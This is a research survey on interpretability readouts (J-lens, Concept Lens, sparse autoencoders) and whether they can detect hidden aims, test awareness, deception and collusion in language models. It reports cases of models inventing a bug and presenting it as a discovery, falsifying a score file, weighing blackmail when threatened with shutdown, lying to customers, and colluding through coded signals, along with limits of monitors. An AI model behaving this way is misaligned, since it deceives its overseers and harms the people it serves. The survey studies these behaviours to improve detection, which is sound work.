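Missing phrases can be added to the dictionary as new entries. For their "template lens", the J-lens's developers had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word without using it. The word's direction is the average activation at the end of those passages, relative to the average for other words. On 126 questions with an unstated middle step, the template lens did about equally well whether the unstated concept took one token or four, while the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts. However, someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance (about 12,700 words here), and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model. The template lens also sometimes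 jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that has the model generate candidate phrases instead of using a fixed list. Suppose a prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to get to "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", but the J-lens can show only "black". Concept Lens gives the model the prompt and the clue "black" and collects likely completions.

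The method next finds a direction for each candidate phrase as a whole, because averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction. It puts the phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over that unrelated sentence retain traces of the phrase, so subtracting the sentence's usual activations leaves a direction for the phrase. The method then ranks candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

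Gong and colleagues tested the new directions by splitting each of 500 single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They checked which of the 500 words' own J-lens directions was closest to the new direction for the split word. The closest was the original word's direction in at least 98 percent of cases on all five open models, compared with at most 67 percent for an average of the two halves.

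Finding whole phrases in the model's state was harder. On 2,400 fill-in prompts like the one about the black hole, Concept Lens put the intended phrase in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time on average. This rose to 54.5 percent when the clues came from the R-lens, a later variant of the J-lens that reads early layers better. The template lens reached only 21.7 percent, largely because its list contained only about a quarter of the phrases.

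Concept Lens failed mostly because it didn't propose the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers added the phrase by hand, it ranked in the top ten between 80 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the model and lens. Some of the remaining misses may not be errors in the method, since a model might answer a question without representing the phrase the researchers had in mind.

The model sees the prompt while proposing candidates, so a phrase could get onto the list because of the text rather than the activation. The ranking step guards against this. In a test that kept the candidates fixed but substituted the activation from another prompt, the ranking shifted toward that prompt's concept.

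Phrases can also name properties that exist only in context. In one example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same remark was sincere in a different conversation. In another, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The readout for the contradictory puzzle shifted toward "contradiction between the statements", although the answer did not indicate a problem.

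These results suggest that the flat list of words omits relations that are present in the activation. But they are illustrations, with no measured error rate, and Concept Lens can show a relation only if the model generates a phrase for it. The method is also slow, taking about 4 seconds to read all 52 layers at one position in a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). At that rate, a 1,000-token conversation would take more than an hour. The method is therefore better suited to examining a few suspicious positions than to constant monitoring.

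### Results on other models

The J-lens's developers worked with Anthropic's own models. Gong and colleagues used it on five open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and it gave usable clues on all of them, so their work is also a useful check on the original method.

The J-lens did much worse in an independent test on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test compared it with the logit lens by measuring how highly each ranked the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to build the J-lens did not change the result.

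*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also finds the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the model, but argues that prediction isn't its purpose. Poor prediction is therefore weaker evidence against the J-lens than it may seem. A better test, which was not part of the GPT-2 experiment, is whether a lens shows a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts of this kind. It beat them overall with as few as 10 texts.

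It did, however, check predictions up to five tokens ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage, and the logit lens did better there too. This may be because small models have less of the structure that the J-lens reads, or because GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well. The J-lens's developers have not established how the J-space changes with model size, so anyone monitoring a small model this way should first test the lens on that model.

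## Have word-indexed readouts caught aims that the text does not show?

The J-lens would be most useful for safety if it showed aims that a model's output does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to transcripts from alignment audits, in which Anthropic looks for harmful tendencies in its models, and to two models that researchers had trained to have hidden aims. An unstated aim is a context-only property because the same words can serve different aims.

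### Readings from audits

In one audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down the same day. As the model read about the affair, the J-lens listed "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it listed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began its reply, the J-lens listed "leverage" again, along with "threatening" and "solution".

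News of an affair is leverage only to someone who could use it against the person involved, so the word "leverage" reflects the situation and not just the email's vocabulary. But it shows only that the model had registered an opportunity, not that it intended to take it. A person reading the emails might well think of blackmail too. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs over six versions of the scenario, so any alarm from a monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of coming blackmail would have been false.

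Audits of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, include actual misconduct. In one case the model had to find a bug, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. In the readout, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. In another case the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared at part of a field name as the model wrote the false values. A field name looks the same whether the number beside it is real or made up, so a detector that scored the word in isolation could not have caught the manipulation.

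The lens can also suggest an explanation for puzzling behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 once searched for recent research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), and an auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in the field. While it read the results, the lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that the model took them for a trick. The reply alone would also be consistent with the model overlooking the results or protecting the company.

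The developers chose these individual transcripts as case studies. They show that revealing words can appear in the readouts, but not how often this happens or how often "fake" or "manipulation" would appear during honest work, such as filling a test database with placeholder names.

A more systematic experiment looked for objections that the model didn't voice. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then made it begin its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than when they forced the preferred option or a plain factual error. Yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option, so the text of those replies didn't show which option it had preferred.

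### Do the listed words affect what the model does?

In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, as though the model suspected a test. To find out whether this suspicion kept it from misbehaving, the researchers picked 28 such words and word fragments from the lens's lists for the same six prompts. They removed the matching directions from the model's middle layers at every position and ran each prompt 30 times. The model then said the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent), up from 0. In the large majority of runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

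Anthropic invited an outside researcher to comment on its paper. The resulting LessWrong post, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, points out that removing the direction for a word like "test" makes the model less likely to write that word. This changes the model's written reasoning, which alone could change its behaviour. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of what the model silently recognised from the effect of what it wrote.

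The reviewer still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were all that mattered, blackmail should have been about as common in those runs as after the removal, which would mean roughly four cases. This is suggestive, but the 52 runs may have come mainly from the less tempting versions of the scenario.

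A training experiment offers cleaner evidence that the listed words matter. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a fake bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Responses were scored from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 and made words like "ethical" and "truth" more common in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so on this test the removal did not make models less honest in general. On a second test, which used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, the removal made both models more deceptive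 but had a larger effect on the trained one.

### Models with implanted aims

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so they can check a detector against the right answer. The first one in the J-lens study had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its developers had saved it at several stages, and the study compared four checkpoints:

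1. a clean baseline;
2. the model after it had trained on invented documents describing reward hacks;
3. the model after further training on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned;
4. the model after safety training, which removed only part of the problem.

The researchers gave each of the four checkpoints 40 ordinary coding prompts, made the reply begin with "I", and counted words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten. For a prompt requesting a function that checks credit card numbers, the baseline's list had words like "code" and "request", while the other three had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Over all 40 prompts, the baseline showed essentially no deception words and the others showed many. None of the four showed any on prompts unrelated to coding, consistent with the misbehaviour being specific to coding.

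The deception words appeared by the second checkpoint, before the model had received any reward for cheating, so they might partly reflect the documents about coding and cheating it was trained on rather than a plan. But the signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, so it partly tracked the behaviour. It also appeared on the 20 prompts that mentioned no test or evaluation. The lens flagged the model as suspicious, but the experiment doesn't show that it could distinguish the model's dishonest replies from its honest ones.

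The second model organism had a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, have odd biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. It had also learned to cater to these biases without telling the user. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, whether users asked for a recipe, asked the model about itself, or asked a neutral question like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the objective, or for the trained model when it was read with the logit lens.

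Nothing in a multiplication problem hints at such an objective, so the evidence has to come from the model itself. The reviewer was "very impressed", because finding this objective had taken many researchers a while. But the researchers who counted "reward" and "bias" already knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick those words out from a list that also contained "assistant", "bot" and "prompt". The reviewer adds that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time. An aim that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace.

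### From telling words to a detector

A monitor needs a score that works on conversations nobody has picked out in advance. The J-lens's developers built a simple one for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The score is the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" minus its average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

To check the J-lens score, the researchers compared it with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a more compute-intensive tool that turns an activation into a written description. Across about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, the NLA flagged 198 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. When the researchers rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all eleven, significantly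 on eight.

As with the probe for high-stakes conversations, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, because only 0.2 percent of positions are positive. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch about 20 percent of the positions the NLA flagged. Over the whole set, that is about 40 correct flags and 940 false ones. The NLA's own flags may also be wrong, so the AUROC measures agreement between two tools, not accuracy.

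On real traffic, the developers compared the spread of scores but did not set a threshold or count false alarms. Ten of the sixteen test suites scored above ordinary Claude conversations. The choice of words may be part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, "fictional" often ranked highly when Claude was only playing a character, so role-play could be mistaken for awareness of a test. The developers suggest having a language model filter out such cases.

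A stricter test requires a label for each reply indicating whether the model actually thought it was being evaluated. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to supply this label itself. It learned from about 164,000 invented documents that models of its kind add § to their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep adding the symbol but stop mentioning the symbol or evaluation in its reasoning.

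Without further instructions, the model added the symbol to 91 percent of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to none of its answers to a set of harmful requests used for safety testing. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models and said that it was under evaluation, it added the symbol to 94 percent of its answers to the harmful requests. So the model did use the symbol in response to the idea of evaluation, although by default it mostly reacted to exam-like questions.

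Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested 22 scores based on the J-lens, ten probes, and a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none predicted it reliably. This is the strongest evidence so far against using the lens to detect evaluation awareness, since the test had a label for each reply and the cues were conspicuous. But the result may partly be due to the model's training. The J-lens reads what a model is ready to output, and this one had been trained not to mention evaluation. A model without that training might be easier to read.

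A commenter on the LessWrong review reported a preregistered test of whether the lens adds anything to reading the text. The test used a small open model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. On new data, the lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur. The gap was smaller than the margin set in advance for success. An informal report on one model deserves little weight, but most of the other experiments lack this comparison.

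*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* therefore recommends the lens for forming hypotheses rather than confirming them. It predicts "many false positives" and doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important. An investigator can tolerate both problems by treating each suspicious word as a lead and checking it another way. For example, the reviewer of the invented search results would not have thought of a prompt injection without the lens.

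The J-lens's developers also tested how well an automated investigator could follow up such leads. They gave a language model six transcripts and 18 claims about what another model had been thinking, and let it look up the lens's top 25 words at any position. A grader model scored its conclusions out of ten, with five points for the right answer and five for good evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA. One of the four was a blackmail scenario in which the model under study never mentioned a test.

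The lens did much worse on the other two. In one, the model saw a rule that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for an odd number, and the model answered 42. The investigator had to decide, among other things, whether the model realised that its answer achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found suggestive but inconclusive. The lens scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the NLA. A list of words can indicate that the model was representing reward, but it can't easily express that the model chose its answer because of the reward.

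In the other, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. The investigator had to say whether the model had assumed the user was Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed no Russian-related words that early, so the investigator answered no and lost points. But the answer key came from the NLA study, so the NLA could be wrong where the two tools disagree.

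### What an absent word can mean

When a model lies, it may still represent the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests this with models acting as customer-service agents. A neutral question first confirms that the model knows what the customer is owed, such as a refund. The model then gets a business reason to withhold it, and many models lie without being told to.

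The study used the J-lens in a separate pilot, not on those conversations. The pilot covered two open models and 16 short scenarios, and its deceptive prompts explicitly told the model to deny that the customer was eligible. The researchers measured how strongly the lens favoured "yes" over "no". At the customer's question, honest and deceptive instructions gave similar readings. At the first word of the reply, "yes" was weaker under deceptive instructions, but this may only mean that the model was about to say no. In one of the two models, readings at the question differed between eligible and ineligible customers, so the lens could pick up the truth before the model lied. The researchers caution that such readings do not directly measure belief.

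In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) treated the absence of certain words from the lens as evidence of belief. They wanted a model that would accept any statement placed between special tags in its prompt, such as "New York is the capital of Canada". They fine-tuned a small open model on documents about thousands of such "facts", each document preceded by its fact in the tags. To test whether the model believed new statements in the tags or only played along, they measured how strongly words like "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens as it answered.

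These words appeared strongly in the original model, even though it was processing text in which the fine-tuned model treated the statement as true. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as rare as they were for true statements. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact showed few such words for that fact but many for other false facts, so fine-tuning had not simply broken the lens.

The comparison shows that the lens can respond to how a statement relates to a model's knowledge, which the statement's wording doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence of what the model believes, because training a model to assert something could remove "false" from the words it is ready to say while leaving a representation of the truth somewhere the lens doesn't read. Sutradhar and Roger conclude only that the lens gives no sign of the model treating the fact as false.

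So when "deception" is missing from a monitor's list, the model may be honest, it may be misbehaving in a well-practised way, or training may have taught it not to voice the idea.

### Collusion between agents

Collusion is especially relational because it exists only between agents. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for it in groups of four agents running on the same model. In half the runs, two of the four agents had private instructions to work together against the group's task, for instance by discrediting a sound audit of a biased hiring system.

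Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the lens's top ten. So did 33 of the same 100 agents when the researchers gave them honest instructions. One reason may be that the list included words like "wrong" and "bias", which could also come up in an honest discussion of a biased system. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apologies", were far more specific, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. The researchers chose the word groups by looking at these colluders' lists, so the gap would probably be smaller on new data.

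Clearer evidence came from a card game in which one player secretly tells another how favourable the card count is, using innocent-looking table talk whose second meaning they have agreed in private. After a cheerful remark that meant "hot", the receiver's activations contained words associated with a hot count in 62 percent of cases. For the other two signals, the figures were 41 and 54 percent. An honest player who read the same table and message, but was not part of the agreement, showed the words for any given count at most 10 percent of the time.

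The receiver also appears to use these words. It normally misread 2 percent of negative counts as hot. Swapping the strengths of "HOT" and "Negative" in its activations, everywhere except at the position that produced the answer, raised this to 30 percent, and a slightly stronger swap raised it to 57 percent. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

To detect collusion without a list of suspicious words, Molinari and Bettineschi compare the agents with one another. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent $i$'s active J-lens words that concept $c$ accounts for, weighted by strength. Two agents share the concept to the degree

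$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}},$$

and the method subtracts the average degree to which either of them shares it with the $N-2$ other agents:

$$r_{ij,c} = \max\left(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}\left(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\right)\right).$$

If "audit" has a share of 0.2 in all four agents, no pair differs from the others and the result is 0. If "mislead" has a share of 0.1 in two agents and 0 in the others, the result for those two is 0.1. Each pair's score is the average of these results over concepts, layers and turns, and the highest pair score determines how suspicious the run is rated.

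On the benchmark's main scenarios, this method had an average AUROC of 0.921 over four models. A probe trained on labelled examples of collusion reached 0.993. Scoring each agent's activations for 18 words such as "conceal" and "scheme" reached only 0.745, so comparing agents detected this relational property better than looking for particular words in each. The comparison method's AUROC rose from 0.781 after one round to 0.921 after three.

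The method assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When the researchers tried it on scenarios with different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers, its AUROC fell to 0.519, because honest agents with similar roles also share concepts that the others lack. The probe scored 0.729 on these scenarios. They also allowed only one observation per agent, so the roles may not explain the whole drop. Even in the main scenarios, the colluders share private instructions as well as a plan, so two honest agents who share a confidential briefing might also look like colluders. Checking this would require a test in which some honest pairs share a private briefing.

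## Do sparse autoencoder features follow meaning or wording?

Unlike a word-indexed dictionary, which contains only words, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have a feature that stands for "the writer has changed her mind" or "this answer is wrong". But an SAE learns its features through training that rewards only accurate reconstruction of activations, and a feature that follows wording may improve reconstruction more than one that follows meaning.

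### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest strengths. Training adjusts the matrices to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$, averaged over millions of token positions. Some SAEs have no fixed $K$ and instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so every active feature increases the penalty. Either way, the SAE has to describe each token with a small number of features, and the formula has no term for meaning or for the neighbouring tokens.

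Minimising total squared error favours patterns that come up often. Suppose that in 100,000 tokens of text, a feature for the phrase "of the" applies 500 times and lowers the squared error by 2 each time, a total of 1,000. A feature for "the speaker has just contradicted himself" applies 5 times and lowers the error by 20 each time, a total of 100. If the dictionary has room for only one, the "of the" feature reduces the total more, even though the other lowers the error ten times as much each time it applies.

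The 2024 post *Tokenized SAEs* compared a model's activation at the end of a text with its activation for the last token alone, and found them strongly similar at every depth and model size tested. Using the last two or three tokens gave an even closer match. So much of what an SAE has to reconstruct is information about the last few tokens. The most common short sequences can also occur more than a million times as often as rare ones. Many features therefore fire almost exclusively on a single token. But in one SAE for a late layer of GPT-2 small, about 24 percent of features did not respond to any short sequence presented by itself.

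The post's remedy was a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to its output, so the dictionary no longer needs features for the part of the activation that this vector supplies. When 20 features were scored by hand, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), but the sample was tiny and the model was small. Of the first 25 features in the new dictionary, most still followed word parts or short phrases, and only one followed the overall theme of a text (movie storylines).

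### Why a stable cue survives

Frequency may not be the only cause. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparsity favours whatever stays the same across examples, even with a perfect dictionary.

Consider texts in which somebody gives up on one approach to a problem and tries another. Many of them contain the word "wait", but otherwise they have little wording in common. Ma and colleagues model the activation for such a text as

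$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the stable cue and $g$ is a random vector that stands for everything that varies. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other, and its squared length is 1 on average. The dictionary $W$ contains exactly these $k$ directions, so without a sparsity penalty it could copy $h$ perfectly.

With the penalty, the SAE's strengths are the $z$ that minimises

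$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be worked out separately. If the activation has the component $c$ along some direction, the best strength is $c$ moved toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$ to begin with. The cue has one large component, so it loses only a little. The varied part consists of many small components, with a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ each, and most of them vanish. The theorem puts a ceiling on what remains:

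$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Here $u$ is the cutoff $\lambda/2$ measured in standard deviations of one small component. Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.75, whatever $k$ is. If the varied part is spread over 4 directions, about 42 percent of its squared length remains. If it is spread over 100, $u$ is 2.5 and the theorem's upper bound is 1.4 percent (the exact figure is about 0.24 percent). Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features.

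The model leaves out a lot, as they acknowledge. A real SAE has to find its directions during training, and reasoning surely has more structure than evenly spread noise. The theorem also doesn't establish that SAEs prefer wording, because $v_1$ need not be a word. If a language model had one stable direction for "this approach has failed", $v_1$ would be that direction, and "wait", "hold on" and "on second thought" would make up the varied part that disappears. The feature Templeton and colleagues found for functions that add numbers suggests that language models do have some stable directions for meanings. So the theorem predicts that features follow what is stable, and it takes an experiment to find out whether that is the wording.

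### Planting tokens in other text

Ma and colleagues first looked for "reasoning features" the way many earlier studies had. They took 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models.

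For each candidate, they next listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, and inserted a few of these into ordinary text. They tried several insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them along with the words that usually come before them. Each feature's class depends on the insertion method that raised its activation the most. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates were sensitive to the inserted tokens.

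That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues report how many candidates fell into each class for 14 of the combinations, and the table adds up these counts for 1,400 features. The AUROC column shows how well a feature would separate texts with inserted tokens from the same texts without them, assuming the feature's values form bell curves of equal width in both groups.

| Class | Shift $d$ after insertion | AUROC at the lower limit | Share of candidates |
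|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 26% |

The weak class is poor evidence that features follow wording. "Wait" is evidence that somebody is changing course, so even a good feature for changing course might respond to it slightly, and picking the best of several insertion methods pushes every result upward. The large effects are harder to dismiss. Actual reasoning text raised the activation of the top 100 candidate features by an average of 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the combination, and a few tokens planted in text with no reasoning raised it about as much, by 0.52 to 1.47.

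Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, 248 of the remaining candidates, which were all in the context-dependent class. For each feature, Gemini also received the tokens that activated it most and some of the texts that activated it. Gemini guessed what the feature was detecting and then tried to show that it was something other than reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that matched the guess, and it paraphrased reasoning texts to change their style but keep their logic. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against the feature if it produced less than 5 percent of that highest activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three texts of each kind that counted against the feature.

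None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal tone of "We are given".

This test shows that counterexamples exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A feature that classified 95 percent of ordinary texts correctly could still fail against an opponent that sees its activations and gets ten attempts. The test may be an appropriate standard for a safety monitor, because someone trying to evade the monitor will also look for wording it misses, but it is too harsh for a researcher who wants to know what a feature usually means.

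The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is also strict. A single feature has to respond to reasoning, ignore ordinary text with reasoning-like phrases, and stay stable under paraphrase. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature might mix wording with some real sign of reasoning, or that the information might be spread over many features. The result also covers only reasoning, so it is not direct evidence about features for deception or sandbagging.

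They also tried strengthening three of the candidate features while the model answered exam questions. They describe the effects as minimal changes or losses, but strengthening one feature cut accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. That drop doesn't show what the feature represents, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can damage a model's answers.

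### Living rooms and bad grammar

A much simpler case also shows a feature following wording rather than meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature that detects whether a sentence mentions a living room. They found one described as "mentions of living rooms", which had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on the same kind of sentences translated into French. When they translated just the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. The description was therefore too broad, but someone who saw only the description and the English test results would have had no reason to suspect this.

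Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical English, which no list of individual words could detect because grammar depends on how words relate. On a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the feature's AUROC was only 0.76. But many of the labels looked wrong when the researchers read the sentences where the feature and label differed. They had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label for 25 percent of them. On the disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Language models are not an ideal authority on this, since they may make the same mistakes as the model under study.

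So features aren't confined to wording. But a language model usually writes a feature's description from the texts that activate the feature most. If all those texts are in English, the description can't show whether the feature responds to living rooms or only to the English phrase *living room*.

### Temporal SAEs

If describing one token at a time steers an SAE toward wording, a different training target might steer it toward meaning. Temporal SAEs still describe one token at a time, but their training also favors features that change slowly from token to token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one for comparison in *Beyond Token Scale*. A fifth of its features are also trained to rebuild the activation without the other features, and to have strengths at one token that resemble those at the token next to it more than those at other tokens in the same training batch.

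The idea is that a text about volcanoes stays about volcanoes while the words change from one token to the next. That works for topics, but Der and colleagues, who developed the turn-averaged SAE described earlier, object that many concept features fire at scattered positions across a text and don't vary smoothly. A change of plan may also take only a few words, so a preference for slow change could work against a feature that marks when it happens.

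### Averaging over a turn

If $\bar x$ is the average activation over a turn, which is all that a turn-averaged SAE encodes, each activation can be written as

$$x_t = \bar x + (x_t - \bar x).$$

$\bar x$ is the same at every token in the turn, while the remainder differs from token to token and averages to zero. Topic, tone and persona affect many positions, so much of their effect is in $\bar x$, whereas most of what identifies a particular word is in the remainder. An SAE trained on $\bar x$ can therefore use all its capacity to represent the turn as a whole.

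In the earlier puzzle about the number without a 9, the ordinary SAE had no feature for wrong answers. Der and colleagues also tried a nested SAE, a variant in which half of the features must be able to rebuild the turn's average and all of them together must rebuild single tokens. When applied to the puzzle one token at a time, it had a feature for incorrect answers, as the turn-averaged SAE did. The information was therefore available at individual tokens in this example, but the ordinary SAE had no feature for reading it.

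The turn-averaged feature may respond to the puzzle type rather than to the wrong answer. The texts that activated it most were other puzzles of this type with wrong answers. If the model nearly always gets such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle type would activate on the same texts and receive the same description. Comparing the feature's activation on "95" and on the correct answer, "88", would help to distinguish these possibilities.

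Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) summarises a broader comparison of turn-averaged and ordinary SAE features, in which a language model acted as judge. The judge saw a list of feature descriptions from each kind of SAE for the same turn, and chose the turn-averaged list as more complete 77 percent of the time. It also had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only one list, and succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones.

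Anthropic presents these as preliminary results, and the preference depends on how the judge works. In the full paper, Der and colleagues report 79.7 percent for the main comparison. When they made the judge start from a partly written answer, the figure dropped to 50.6 percent, which is no preference, while another judge reached 84.4 percent under the same condition. They attribute the 50.6 percent to an unreliable judge. The judge saw only another language model's descriptions of the activations, not the activations themselves, so it would miss errors like the one about living rooms.

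### Predicting the next passage

An average over a turn still contains traces of the wording, and an SAE that has to copy the average still has some use for them. Wang and colleagues therefore separated the size of the unit from the training target. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran the model on each chunk separately, and averaged the activations within it. From these averages they trained three kinds of chunk-level SAE:

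- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average of the chunk it has just encoded.
- Cross-Chunk encodes one chunk and has to predict the average of the chunk next to it, which it has not seen.
- Joint-Chunk does both with one dictionary, but may use only half of its features for the prediction.

Two neighbouring passages about an eruption may have few words in common, so Cross-Chunk gains little from a feature for a particular phrase and much more from a feature for volcanoes.

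Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no rule about surface form was enough to explain the pattern. Most Mean-Chunk features failed this test, but 34.8 percent passed, compared with 17.2 percent for an ordinary SAE trained on the same text.

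Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages that share few words. Given one passage, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The right passage was among Cross-Chunk's first five choices 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level SAE. Guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, so both results show that SAE features contain much more than vocabulary. But Cross-Chunk had an advantage, because it was trained to predict other passages from the same document, and knowing a passage's topic is enough for most of this task.

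### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on five reasoning relations, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after running into an obstacle). For each relation, they had a language model write 500 passages, used 400 to choose the best feature in each dictionary, and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature flagged at most 5 percent of a sample of ordinary documents.

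Each test passage then got two rewrites. The first kept the relation but removed the words that usually go with it. For backtracking, this might be "The road was flooded, so they drove back and took the bridge". The second kept those words but removed the relation, as in "Please wait by the entrance", which uses "wait" without any backtracking.

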